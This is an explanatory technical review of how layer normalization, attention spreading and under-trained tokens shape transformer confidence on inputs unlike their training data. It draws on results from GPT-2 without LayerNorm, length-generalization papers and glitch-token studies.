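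Wider training ranges reduce error on large coefficients, up to a point. When the coefficients reached 10, a model trained on [−5, 5] had an error of 1.61, compared with 27 for the model trained on [−1, 1]. But its error on small coefficients was 0.01, about a thousand times higher than the other model's. A model trained on [−100, 100] had errors above 2,000 at every scale tested.

### Removing the final normalization

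If the final normalization were merely clipping a correct answer, removing it should bring the correct answer out. Naim and colleagues tried this in two ways. They deleted the final normalization from a trained model, and they trained a new model that never had one. These are the errors on straight lines:

| Model | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With final normalization | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.1 |
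| Normalization deleted after training | 434 | 1,239 | 1,676 | 1,734 | 1,558 |
| Trained without it | 0.000004 | 0.025 | 0.63 | 5.11 | 36.0 |

Deleting the normalization layer from a trained model makes its predictions very inaccurate, even at the training scale. A squared error of 434 means that predictions are typically off by about 21, when no target is larger than 2. This happens because the output weights were trained on vectors of a fixed length and now receive much longer ones. The failure is weak evidence about what rule the model had learned, so Naim and colleagues interpret it cautiously.

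The model trained without a final normalization is the cleaner comparison. It predicts very well at the training scale but fails beyond it in nearly the same way as the original. Naim and colleagues conclude that the final normalization can't be the only cause of the failure. As further support, they multiply all the function values in the prompt by a factor and check whether the prediction grows by the same factor. The least-squares prediction does, but the predictions of both transformers grow much more slowly.

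We can expect this result regardless of what the model has learned. Both tests enlarge the function values in the prompt but leave the query between −1 and 1, so the residual stream at the query's position starts from an ordinary embedding. The sublayers of a pre-norm model can add only a vector of bounded length to it. The prediction is therefore bounded however large the function values become, even without a final normalization.

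The second row of the table fits this account. With the normalization deleted, the error rises, then levels off and falls slightly, which would be odd if the stream kept growing with the coefficients. Getting unbounded predictions from such a model would require scaling the query itself. The ablation therefore shows that the failure doesn't depend on the final normalization, but not how a transformer with no bound would behave in this test.

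Other experiments in the same paper show more directly that boundedness doesn't fully explain the failures. A model trained on inputs between 0 and 1 failed on inputs between −1 and 0, which are no larger in magnitude. A simpler network, which averages a summary of each example and uses neither attention nor normalization, had an error of 42 at σ = 10, worse than the transformer's 27. A hybrid model did work, with an error of 0.08 at σ = 10. Its transformer computes features from the inputs alone, and ridge regression, a variant of least squares, then fits the function values, so the predictions scale with those values by construction.

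Enlarging the range of possible outputs is not enough either. When Naim and colleagues doubled the learned scales in a trained model's final normalization, the error at σ = 10 fell from 27 to 17, but the error at σ = 1 rose to 0.73. Models trained from the start with larger scales were accurate at σ = 1, but their errors at σ = 10 were about 38, compared with the original model's 27.

### Attention narrows as the query grows

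Attention without normalization selects a single token when its inputs grow, and in a pre-norm model the scores should level off before the selection is complete. Naim and colleagues measured how far the process goes. Their measure is the effective context size,

1 / (a₁² + a₂² + … + a_n²)

where a₁, …, a_n are the attention weights at the query's position. If all n weights are equal, the result is n, and if one token has all the weight, it is 1. Weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give about 1.85.

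The experimenters kept the examples in the training range and drew the query from increasingly wide intervals. In the first layer, the average effective context size fell to about 1.8 when the interval was nine times as wide as in training. A full prompt has 81 tokens, so the query's position was attending to very few of them. Normalizing queries and keys bounds the attention scores, but evidently the bound still allows attention to concentrate almost completely.

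It is less clear that this concentration causes the errors. The concentration was measured by scaling the query, while the errors in the table come from scaling the coefficients. Flattening a trained model's attention weights, by dividing the scores by a temperature, didn't reduce its error. A temperature of 2 raised the error at σ = 10 from 27 to 30, and nearly uniform attention raised it to 41. Naim and colleagues also trained models from scratch with five other attention rules, including linear attention, which has no softmax, and sparsemax, which can give tokens a weight of exactly zero. At σ = 10, these models' errors ranged from 28 to 38, and a two-layer model with attention but no feed-forward sublayers had an error of 39.

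### When removing normalization helps

Removing normalization can work for counting, where the right answer grows with the input. In *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers*, Ouellette, Pfister and Jud (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to output, for each cell in a colored grid, how many cells share its color. They trained on grids of up to 6 by 6 cells and tested on larger ones. They scored an answer as correct only if every cell was right after rounding.

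| Model | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 | 12×12 | 20×20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer layer | 32% | 25% | 25% | 27% | 31% |
| No LayerNorm, no attention softmax | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LayerNorm restored in the attention sublayer | 99.97% | 99% | 81% | 46% | 34% |
| LayerNorm restored in the feed-forward sublayer | 97% | 75% | 41% | 28% | 34% |

The softmax must be removed because its weights add up to 1, so if a blue cell spreads its attention evenly over all blue cells, the average is the same for two blue cells as for twenty. In the model that worked, each cell gave a weight of about 0.23 to every cell of its own color, so the total grew with the count and a linear layer could convert it into the right number. A LayerNorm after that step divides the total by a number that also grows. The model can learn to compensate for this over the range of counts in training,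 but the compensation fails beyond that range.

Ouellette and colleagues isolated the effect with an even simpler task, in which a feed-forward network must return its five input numbers unchanged. They trained it on numbers between −0.5 and 0.5 and tested it on numbers between −1 and 1. Without LayerNorm, the mean squared error on the wider range was 0.00008. With a LayerNorm after the output, it was 0.115, about a third of the error from always returning zeros.

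These are tiny models on purpose-built tasks, but they illustrate both a benefit and a risk of removing normalization. A network without normalization can carry a growing quantity through to its output, which counting requires. If that output were a logit, the same growth would push confidence toward 1.

### A classifier that reads scaled numbers

One set of experiments does use a classifier. In *SSA*, Naim and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer to judge whether every number in a sequence is positive. The training sequences had 11 to 40 numbers, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In the tests, they used standard deviations up to 30 and sequences of up to 200 numbers.

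The models handled longer sequences of ordinary numbers, but a single very large number could cause errors. In one sequence that contained the number 70, an attention layer gave that token nearly all the weight, and the model predicted that every number was positive. The models could distinguish positive from negative numbers when given them one at a time, so they had the necessary information but did not combine it. A large input also caused errors on linear functions. For f(x) = x and the inputs 100, −1.09, 0.78, 0.26 and 0.42, a model predicted −1.21, −0.28, 2.15, 0.96 and 0.65.

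The remedy in *SSA* replaces the exponential in the attention softmax with a power. A positive score z becomes (1 + bz)ⁿ, where b and n are learned. In the earlier example with scores of 16 and 8, softmax gave the first token a weight of 0.9997. With b = 1 and n = 2, the new rule gives it 289/(289 + 81), or 0.78, and scaling up both scores by the same factor never raises this weight above 0.8. Models with this rule made fewer errors over a wider range of scales and lengths, but they still performed poorly when inputs and functions both moved far from the training distribution.

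Larger models that read numbers as text behaved differently. After fine-tuning on the task, Llama 3.1 8B handled sequences with large numbers but failed on sequences longer than those in its training data. Its success with large numbers is plausible because the embedding of the text "70" is not 70 times as long as that of "1".

These experiments measure error rates, not the classifier's confidence. Scaling these inputs also differs from scaling noise images, because multiplying every number in a sequence by a positive factor α leaves the correct answer unchanged. A model that stayed confident at every α could therefore be justified in its confidence.

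The regression results have a similar limitation. They confirm that normalization stops a transformer's output from growing, but the output can level off at a value corresponding to any level of confidence. If the boundary values above were logit gaps between two classes, a gap of 0.39 would mean 60% confidence, while a gap of 30 would mean confidence within 10⁻¹³ of 1.

### GPT-2 without normalization

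Baroni and colleagues made versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm, which are closer to the networks the theorem covers because language models output probabilities. They replaced each standard deviation with a fixed number, its average over a batch at the moment of removal, so the remaining operation works much like batch normalization at test time.

Replacing all the normalization layers at once breaks the model beyond repair, so the experimenters replaced them one at a time while continuing to train on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, they started with the normalizations before the feed-forward sublayers, then replaced those before attention's queries and keys, those before its values, and the model's final normalization, at step 722 of 800. The whole process used about 410 million tokens. They also added a penalty to discourage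 the residual stream from having very different lengths at different positions, since nothing downstream would even them out.

Removing normalization raised the loss very little on familiar kinds of text. The first column below gives the mean loss on a version of The Pile from which Baroni and colleagues removed every sequence containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText. The second column gives the mean loss on the unfiltered Pile.

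| GPT-2 XL | Filtered Pile | Full Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.374 | 2.444 |
| Same extra training, LayerNorm kept | 2.382 | 2.467 |
| LayerNorm removed | 2.399 | 130.2 |

Three samples out of 10,000 account for nearly all of the difference between the 130.2 and the original model's loss. Samples are about 1,000 tokens long, so the average loss within those three must be around 400,000, and Baroni and colleagues report individual losses of up to 5 million. The model still predicts most text nearly as well as the original does, with a median loss on the full Pile of 1.09, against 1.01. The central 99.9% of its losses extended up to 48.6, against 43.0 for the original.

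The samples are in an appendix. One is a court opinion about health insurance rules, with page breaks in the middle of the text. Another begins with Bitcoin source code, and the third contains a software license and the header of a C++ file. In each sample, the first loss above 50 comes right after a line break, on a page-break character, a tab or a second line break. These combinations didn't occur in the fine-tuning text. The losses then rise. In the Bitcoin code, the loss is still around 11 at the word "init" and reaches 600,000 at the next token, a pair of parentheses.

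Losses of this size are impossible in the original model. In GPT-2, a token's loss and its logit gap differ by at most 10.8, so a loss of 5 million requires a gap of almost 5 million. GPT-2 XL's vectors have 1,600 entries, so with scales of 1, a normalized vector has a length of at most 40. Two rows of the output matrix would have to be 125,000 apart to produce such a gap. Without normalization, the logits are a linear function of the residual stream, so making the stream a thousand times longer in the same direction makes every gap roughly a thousand times larger.

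Baroni and colleagues interpret the losses as extreme overconfidence, meaning that the model assigns essentially zero probability to the true next token. This seems right, though the losses alone don't determine how much probability the top prediction gets, because several wrong tokens could share the top logit. With logit gaps in the hundreds of thousands, a tie close enough to split the probability is unlikely.

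The extra training alone doesn't explain the breakdown. The comparison model in the second row of the table was trained on the same text for the same number of steps but kept its LayerNorm, and its loss on the full Pile stayed normal. The unfamiliar characters alone don't explain it either. Tabs were the most common of the missing tokens, with over 4 million in a sample of a million sequences, so the 10,000 test samples probably contained tens of thousands of them, and nearly all caused no problem. The small, medium and large versions of GPT-2 also didn't break down in this way on the full Pile after their LayerNorm was removed, with mean losses between 2.66 and 2.89.

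Further measurements suggest why the rare failures are so severe. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the stream at the first token of a text grows to a length of about 3,600, far longer than at other positions. In the version without LayerNorm, it stays between roughly 300 and 500. The models without LayerNorm had learned to keep their streams at an even length on text like the fine-tuning data. Nothing enforces this on other text, and once a vector is too long, every later layer receives it at full length.

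Confidence changed modestly on ordinary text. GPT-2 Medium's expected calibration error rose from about 0.019 to 0.034 (the paper prints the first figure as 0.0019 but gives its confidence interval as 0.018 to 0.020). GPT-2 XL's rose only from 0.022 to 0.025.

Of the evidence here, this study comes closest to showing that a language model without normalization can produce the runaway logits that the 2019 proof describes, on real text and without anyone trying to cause them. It doesn't test the theorem, because the experimenters didn't multiply anything by α. The texts on which the model failed were of a different kind from the training data, and their residual streams may have changed direction as well as length.

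### Adding a longer and longer vector

Researchers often change a language model's behaviour by adding a vector to its residual stream as it runs, a technique called steering. A common choice for this vector, v, is the average internal vector on texts that have some property, minus the average on texts that don't. The experimenter multiplies v by a strength α, and increasing α moves the stream from its original value h along the straight line h + αv. Meinke and colleagues similarly moved along random lines away from photographs, but their lines started at the network's input rather than inside the network.

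*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives how the steering strength α affects next-token probabilities, including their limit in a transformer as α becomes very large, and tests the theory on several current language models. It also cites earlier experiments that tracked the probabilities of individual tokens, or the frequency of a target behaviour, as the strength increased.

For a pre-norm model with a final normalization, the calculation for a scaled embedding carries over, with v in place of the embedding. The logits tend to

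U · Norm(v)

and the text no longer matters in this limit. If the experimenter adds the vector at every position, the model ends up with the same next-token probabilities at every step.

Confidence may rise or fall on the way there, depending on the direction of v. The two-unit network from the first section shows both cases. Start from the hidden vector (2, 1) and add α times either (1, 0) or (0, 1), with and without an RMSNorm before the output:

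| α | Add (1, 0), with RMSNorm | Add (1, 0), without | Add (0, 1), with RMSNorm | Add (0, 1), without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.780 | 0.881 | 0.780 | 0.881 |
| 1 | 0.793 | 0.953 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| 10 | 0.804 | 0.999994 | 0.563 | 0.881 |
| 100 | 0.804 | effectively 1 | 0.507 | 0.881 |

Without normalization, a vector that favors one class drives confidence to 100%, and a vector that the output layer doesn't use leaves confidence unchanged. With normalization, the first vector raises confidence only to 80.4%, and the second lowers it almost to 50%. In a real model, the limit could be anywhere from an even spread over the vocabulary to near certainty, since the ceilings on confidence allow both.

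Ordinary steering may stay well short of this limit. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), for example, adds its vectors after layer 13 with a default strength of 1, so the shift is only as large as the average difference between the two kinds of text. Experimenters choose such strengths to keep the model's output coherent. To see the asymptotic behaviour, they would have to keep increasing α long after the output became useless.

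### The 2019 test on a transformer classifier

None of these experiments scales noise images and records the α at which confidence first reaches 99.9%, as Hein and colleagues did with their ResNets. A Vision Transformer would be the natural model for this test, because its pixel values enter through a linear layer and can grow without limit.

The original procedure would need a change for transformers, however. In a ReLU network, almost every search must eventually reach 99.9% confidence, so the median α describes the network well. In a transformer with a final normalization, confidence along each ray should level off. If it levels off at 97%, the search for 99.9% may never end. If it levels off above 99.9%, the search ends at a finite α and the result looks like that of a ResNet, even though the transformer's logits are bounded. To tell the two kinds of network apart, an experimenter would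 have to keep increasing α past the threshold and record the logit gaps as well as the confidence, because gaps of 50 and 5,000 both round to 100% confidence.

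## What does "far from the training data" mean when the input is text?

The 2019 theorem is about multiplying an input by ever larger numbers, which can't be done with text. A token's number in the vocabulary is only a label, so token 5,000 is not twice token 2,500. A token's embedding can be doubled, but the result is almost never the embedding of another token. Repeating a word makes the text longer but doesn't scale the word's embedding.

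### A finite set of texts has a largest logit

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and reads at most 1,024 of them at a time. That allows 50,257^1,024 full-length inputs, or about 10^4,814, and shorter texts add almost nothing to the total. Because the set of inputs is finite, some text produces the largest logit gap for any fixed weights, with or without normalization. No series of texts can move infinitely far from the training data, so the theorem's limit can't be taken. Distance even has a maximum, since two texts of the same length can't differ at more than 1,024 positions.

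Many newer models have no fixed table of positions, so in principle they can take texts of any length, which makes the set of possible inputs infinite. Their logits are still bounded, provided the number of layers is fixed and the position encodings are bounded. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) shows that a finite vocabulary keeps a transformer's internal vectors within a bounded region at every length. The reasoning is the same as for the sublayers of a pre-norm model, except that the first bound comes from the finite set of token embeddings instead of normalization.

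The argument assumes that attention weights add up to 1. A classifier built like Ouellette and colleagues' counting network would have no attention softmax or final normalization, so input length could play the role of α.

A finite maximum can still be huge. The version of GPT-2 XL without normalization reached logit gaps in the millions on real text.

### Inputs that can still be scaled

Transformers also process data other than text, and some of it consists of numbers that one can multiply:

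| Input | What limits its size |
|---|---|
| Image patches | The largest valid pixel value |
| Audio | The recording format; where a model reads the logarithm of the sound level, multiplying the sound only adds a constant |
| Tabular and time-series values | Often nothing, unless the model first divides each series by its own typical size |
| Learned prompt vectors, trained to take the place of token embeddings | Nothing, but supplying one requires access to the embedding layer |
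| Vectors added to the residual stream | Nothing, but adding one requires access to the model's interior |

Ray scaling makes sense for all of these, and the earlier results about normalization apply. With a chatbot that accepts pictures, one could scale the picture but not the question about it. For text alone, "far from the training data" needs another meaning. It could mean texts longer than those in training, tokens that were rare in training, or new combinations of familiar tokens.

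### Length spreads attention out

Length is the only one of the three that can grow without limit. Longer text adds competing tokens while the gaps between attention scores stay within fixed limits, so attention spreads out. Ray scaling has the opposite effect when nothing normalizes the vectors, because the gaps grow with the vectors and attention narrows to one token.

Suppose one relevant token scores 5 higher than every other token. By Naim and colleagues' formula for a leading token's weight, it holds 60% of the attention among 100 tokens, 13% among 1,000 and 1.5% among 10,000. To keep 60% among 10,000 tokens, it would need a lead of 9.6. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states the general rule that the lead must grow like the logarithm of the length.

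Veličković and colleagues prove that attention must spread out as the text gets longer in a transformer with a finite vocabulary and ordinary softmax attention over the whole text. If a head's highest and lowest scores differ by δ, no token in a text of n tokens can have a weight above e^δ/n. The internal vectors are bounded, so δ has an upper bound that doesn't depend on n, and every weight falls toward zero as n grows.

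How soon this matters depends on the spread, δ. Veličković and colleagues measured it on a code file of about 4,000 tokens and found an average across heads of 5.7 in Gemma 2B and 5.8 in Gemma 7B. At that length, a head with a spread of 5.7 can give at most about 7% of its attention to one token. But the widest spreads were 14.8 and 32.7. Even among a million tokens, a head with a spread of 14.8 can give one token up to 72% of its attention, and a head with a spread of 32.7 can give it practically all. The theorem therefore still allows some heads to attend sharply at the lengths people use today.

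Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16 and report one of that item's features. Its accuracy fell from 98.6% on sets of 16 items to 70.1% on 512 and 12.4% on 16,384.

### One token's influence shrinks, and so can confidence

Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that replacing any one symbol except the last in an input of length n changes a transformer's final vector at the last position by at most a constant divided by n.

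The proof bounds the change layer by layer. If all attention scores lie between −A and A, no position can have a weight above e^(2A)/(n − 1). The vector at the changed position may change a lot, because the residual connection passes the new symbol to later layers. The change reaches every other position only through attention, which multiplies it by a weight of order 1/n. Later layers enlarge these changes by factors that depend on the model's weights but not on n, so the total change at the last position stays of order 1/n.

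Hahn applied the lemma to parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. Changing any one bit changes the correct answer but, in a long string, barely changes the transformer's output. The model must therefore predict almost the same probabilities for two strings with opposite answers. Hahn concludes that the model's predictions approach chance level as strings get longer.

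The idea that long inputs make transformers underconfident comes from this lemma. However, the lemma limits how much two predictions can differ, not how confident each one can be. If a model classifies both strings correctly, its two probabilities are on opposite sides of 50% but very close together, so both must be near 50%. A model that misclassifies one of the strings could give 99% to the same answer for both.

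The constant in the lemma can also be too large for the bound to be informative about texts of any realistic length. With 12 layers and scores between −2.5 and 2.5, Hahn's formula gives a constant above 10^59. Hahn cautions that the results need not reveal practical limits of real language systems.

### What layer normalization repairs

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built transformers by hand that solve such tasks at any length. The simpler one decides whether a string starts with a 1. A special classification token attends to the first symbol with a score lead of c, and the logit is

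s = ± ½ · e^c / (e^c + n − 1)

with a plus sign if the first symbol is 1 and a minus sign if it is 0. Here n counts the special token too. The sign is always right, so accuracy is perfect, but s shrinks toward 0 and confidence toward 50%.

Layer normalization can undo the shrinking. Chiang and Cholak add a layer that clears everything from the vector except s and −s, so that normalization divides by the size of s. If the small constant ε is 0, the result is the same whether s is 0.5 or 0.00005, and larger output weights can make confidence arbitrarily high at every length. With ε above 0, as in all practical implementations, this works only until s² becomes small compared with ε, which eventually happens because s keeps shrinking. Under ray scaling, the vector grows instead, so ε soon stops mattering.

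Their other remedy multiplies all attention scores by the logarithm of n. A lead of 1 then becomes ln n, and the first symbol keeps just over half of the attention at any length. The table compares the versions, with c = 5 for the first two and c = 1 for the third. The output weights would give a logit of 10 if the first symbol held all the attention.

| Positions | Confidence, no LayerNorm | Confidence, LayerNorm with ε = 10⁻⁵ | Confidence, scores times ln n |
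|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.99995 | 0.993 |
| 1,000 | 0.785 | 0.99995 | 0.993 |
| 10,000 | 0.537 | 0.9999 | 0.993 |
| 100,000 | 0.504 | 0.907 | 0.993 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5004 | 0.558 | 0.993 |

In this construction, normalization keeps confidence high, whereas under ray scaling it limits it. But normalization can restore a faint signal from one distant token only if the rest of the vector has been cleared. In an ordinary residual stream, the position's own embedding and many other contributions remain, so dividing by their combined length leaves the signal faint.

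### How a longer text can raise confidence in a wrong answer

In the construction above, the other symbols contribute exactly zero. Chiang and Cholak consider this unlikely in a trained model, so they also analyze a version in which every symbol contributes ½ if it is a 1 and −½ if it is a 0. The logit is then a weighted average over the whole string, so if the string is long enough, the other symbols can outweigh the first.

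The model, again with c = 5 and the same output weights, can also become confidently wrong on a string that starts with 0 and continues with only 1s. At 100 positions, it gives the correct answer with 89% confidence. At 1,000 positions it gives the wrong answer with 99.94% confidence, and at 10,000 with 99.99%. Confidence in the wrong answer rises with length because every added 1 moves the average in the same direction. That confidence is still limited, because an average of numbers between −½ and ½ can't leave that range.

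The spreading of attention therefore doesn't determine whether confidence rises or falls. The average moves toward the middle if the added text is balanced, and toward one side if the text favors that side.

When Chiang and Cholak trained small transformers on this task with strings of length 10 and tested them on strings of length 1,000, accuracy was hardly better than guessing. When they multiplied the attention scores by ln n, the models got perfect accuracy on the long strings. The same change improved English-to-Vietnamese translation by 1 point of BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, when the training sentences had at most 20 tokens and the test sentences had more.

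### Long texts start to look alike

Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025), in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, studied how much an attention layer's output varies between texts of the same length. Outputs for different texts should become more similar as the texts get longer, because an average over many independent tokens varies less than an average over a few. In the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B, the standard deviation of one output coordinate fell roughly as 1/√N for N random tokens without position encodings, so texts 100 times longer varied about a tenth as much. The standard deviation also fell clearly for ordinary sentences, whose tokens are not independent.

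Li and colleagues added a LayerNorm directly after attention in a one-layer model trained on sequences of up to 16 items. Accuracy at finding the largest item rose from 78% to 81% on sequences of 1,024 items, but only from 20.8% to 22.6% on sequences of 16,384. The LayerNorm restores the overall size of the output vector, but each coordinate still varies less between inputs as sequences get longer.

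If attention outputs nearly the same vector for every long text, the prediction depends mostly on the current token. Ray scaling has a similar limit in a pre-norm model, where the embedding grows until the layers' contributions are negligible. In both cases the context has little effect on the prediction, but that doesn't determine how confident the prediction is.

### What happens in language models with long contexts

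Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, measured how attention spreads as texts get longer, using models with 345 million parameters trained on texts of 8,000 tokens. In the model with ordinary full attention, the average entropy of the attention weights rose from 4.44 at 8,000 tokens to 7.07 at 64,000, equivalent to going from an even spread over 85 tokens to one over about 1,180. The model's accuracy at finding one fact hidden in a long text was 100% at 8,000 tokens, 75% at 32,000 and 0% at 128,000. Multiplying the queries by a factor that grows slowly with position, reaching about 1.2 at 64,000 tokens, halved the change in entropy and restored most of the accuracy at 32,000.

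Models can also fail because they attend to the wrong text, even when their attention doesn't spread out. One of the paper's models reads only a fixed number of text blocks at each step, which kept its attention entropy almost constant. Its score still fell from 89% to 25% at 32,000 tokens because it increasingly chose the wrong blocks. Another design with a fixed number of blocks scored 99% even at 512,000 tokens.

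Extra text also matters much less when it doesn't resemble what the model is looking for. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked for the code. With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right code at least 96% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. Filler made of similar sentences about other codes lowered accuracy to between 11% and 21% for texts of 8,000 tokens or more. Across five models and 126,473 trials, the attention left on the original sentence explained 35–58% of the variation in loss, while the logarithm of the length explained 2–8%. Liu did not alter the attention directly, so these are correlations.

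Much of this loss reflects ambiguity in the text rather than error in the usual sense. Some of the similar sentences, about 50 on average in the longest texts, gave the river a different code. Nothing in the text made one code the right one, so splitting the probability evenly would be sensible. In 2,048-token texts with exactly one rival code, an even split would raise the loss by 0.69, but the average increase was 1.37. If the model favored each code equally often and gave no probability to anything else, that increase would require a split of about 93 to 7 in every trial. So spreading attention over contradictory evidence doesn't necessarily produce an uncertain answer.

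### Sharper attention changes the premise

Several remedies make score gaps grow with length, so the theorem on spreading no longer applies. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) describes multiplying the scores by log N, adding a learned constant to the softmax denominator, and keeping only a shortlist of documents before generating the answer.

How fast the multiplier should grow depends on how the competing tokens are arranged. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (Bruno, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes n keys scattered at random over a sphere in d dimensions. The critical multiplier grows like n^(2/(d−1)), which is √n for d = 5. If the multiplier grows more slowly, each key's share of the attention shrinks toward zero as n grows. At the critical rate, a few of the closest keys share the attention, and above that rate the closest key gets all of it. A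 multiplier that grows too fast would therefore make attention select a single token again, as it does when vectors grow without normalization.

*Why Do Accumulated Transformations Extrapolate?* (Godavarti, 2026) proves that, for a broad class of rotation-based position encodings, distant tokens eventually drown out a nearby signal as their number grows, unless something limits the total attention they receive. ALiBi limits it by lowering each token's attention score in proportion to its distance. In the paper's experiments, the ALiBi model performed about equally well at all lengths, while the models with only rotations got worse on very long texts. But the ALiBi model largely ignores distant text, so adding more of it no longer takes the input farther from the training data.

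### Rarely trained tokens have short vectors, not long ones

Developers often build a tokenizer's vocabulary from different text than the model trains on, so some tokens almost never occur in training. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a token in GPT-2's vocabulary that caused strange answers in later models. Text that contains such a token is unlike nearly all of the training data, and one might expect the token's embedding to lie far from the others.

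Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found that tokens that never occur in training have unusually short input embeddings in models that use separate tables for input and output tokens. Apart from weight decay, training changes an input embedding only when its token occurs, so the embedding of an unseen token stays at its small starting value or shrinks toward zero. Land and Bartolo use embedding length to detect such tokens. In the open model OLMo, it closely followed how often each token occurred in the training data.

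The proof of the 2019 theorem needs vectors that grow, but these tokens have short embeddings. Normalization stretches a short vector back to nearly the usual length, but ε limits this. If the entries of an embedding have a root mean square of 0.001 and ε is 10⁻⁵, the normalized vector is only about 30% as long as usual. The unnormalized embedding also adds very little to the residual stream, so the surrounding text and the layers' outputs largely determine the prediction.

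In models that use one table for both input embeddings and output logits, such as GPT-2, every training step instead changes every embedding, because the softmax includes every token, even those absent from the text. The embeddings of tokens that never occur all move in a similar direction, which lets the model give those tokens very negative logits. This widens the largest logit gaps but hardly raises confidence, because those tokens already have almost no probability that could shift to others.

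Land and Bartolo confirmed their candidates by asking each model to repeat the token, a task where normal tokens get a high probability. They counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%. GPT-2 XL had 67 such tokens, Llama 3 8B had 556 and Gemma 2B had 3,161. In GPT-2, tabs and most other control characters also appear untrained, and such characters triggered the extreme losses in the version without normalization.

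If a model gives the right token a probability below 1%, we know it made an error but not how confident it was in another token. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes a detection method, GlitchMiner, that finds problematic tokens by searching for those that maximize the entropy of the model's prediction. This suggests low confidence, but the search can only find tokens that make the model uncertain, so it doesn't rule out others that lead to confident mistakes.

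The problem persists in current models. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi et al., 2026) tested whether models could repeat each token in their vocabulary, spell it and count its characters. In Qwen3.8-27B, 11.86% of tokens failed at least one test. This criterion is much looser than Land and Bartolo's, since a model can use a word correctly and still miscount its letters. Replacing each failing token with familiar tokens that spell the same text fixed 85% of them, averaged over ten models. The same string of letters can therefore be familiar or unfamiliar depending on how the tokenizer divides it. When asked about "fortawesome", one model described a fort-building game, but it correctly described an icon library when a space separated the two words.

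### New combinations of familiar tokens

Training covers a vanishingly small part of the 10^4,814 possible inputs, so most texts of any real length are new combinations of tokens. Because nearly every prompt is new in this sense, novelty can't measure how far a prompt is from the training data. Patterns within a prompt, however, can be more or less common in that data.

*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) isolated this kind of change. Its artificial language consists of the bits 0 and 1 and the instructions "write", "read" and "ignore". A bit follows each instruction, and the bit after "read" must match the one after the most recent "write". In training, 80% of the freely chosen instructions were "ignore". The test sequences had the same length and symbols, but the share of "ignore" was either 98% or 10%.

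Transformers made occasional errors on both kinds of test sequence. A recurrent network, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward, made none in any of 100 training runs. When "ignore" is very common, the relevant "write" can be hundreds of symbols back, and attention may spread over everything in between. This can't explain the errors on the other test sequences, where the relevant "write" is usually close but many older ones compete with it. Training methods that sharpened attention made errors about ten times rarer but didn't eliminate them.

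Liu and colleagues also prove, for a simplified one-layer model, that sharp attention can concentrate on the wrong position. If a head puts all its weight on an outdated "write", the later layers receive the vector that normally represents that bit, and nothing in the vector shows that the bit is outdated. We would therefore expect the model to be as confident as when it is right. This remains a prediction, because Liu and colleagues counted errors and did not measure confidence. It also differs from the theorem's prediction, since confidence would stay at its usual level however unusual the sequence became.

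## Are transformers overconfident on unfamiliar inputs anyway?

Transformers are often overconfident, but most of the evidence suggests that this comes from their training rather than from the inputs' distance from the training data. The 2019 theorem describes confidence in the limit as inputs go to infinity. In practice, a model is overconfident on a set of ordinary, finite inputs if its average confidence on them exceeds its accuracy.

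Whether the theorem applies to a network doesn't determine whether the network is overconfident in practice. The theorem applies to one of Hein and colleagues' digit classifiers, but that classifier needed an astronomically large α to reach 99.9% confidence, so we can't infer from this how confident it will be on images people actually show it. The theorem doesn't apply to a transformer with a final normalization, but the transformer's maximum confidence is so close to 1 that it can still give 99% to a wrong answer, even on familiar text.

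A measurement is relevant here only if it shows how confidence changes as inputs become less like the training data. A model that is just as overconfident on familiar inputs has ordinary miscalibration.

### Predictions drift toward a constant

Confidence often falls on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs become less familiar, predictions tend to approach the optimal constant solution, the single prediction that would minimize average training loss if the network ignored its input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, this is the share of each class among the training labels, so ten equally common classes would each get 10%.

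To measure unfamiliarity, the researchers trained a second, simpler classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs. The unfamiliarity score is the average probability with which this classifier assigns test inputs to the test set. It is 0.5 if the two sets look the same and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. The researchers then measured how far the main network's predictions were from the optimal constant solution.

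They did this for eight training datasets of photographs, faces, skin lesions and product reviews. The test sets included sketches of the same objects, blurred faces, and data from patients from other countries. The higher the unfamiliarity score, the closer the predictions were to the constant. Some of the networks predicted a number together with a standard deviation, and these gave larger standard deviations on unfamiliar inputs, so the drift isn't just outputs shrinking to zero.

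Nearly all of this evidence comes from ResNet and VGG convolutional networks. The only transformer was DistilBERT, a small language model that classified Amazon reviews. Its test was weaker than the others because Kang and colleagues kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model had misclassified, to enlarge the shift. Selecting errors lowers average confidence even without any shift. Suppose a well-calibrated model makes half its predictions with 95% confidence and half with 60%. Its average confidence is 77.5%, but among its errors it is 64%, because most errors come from the less confident half.

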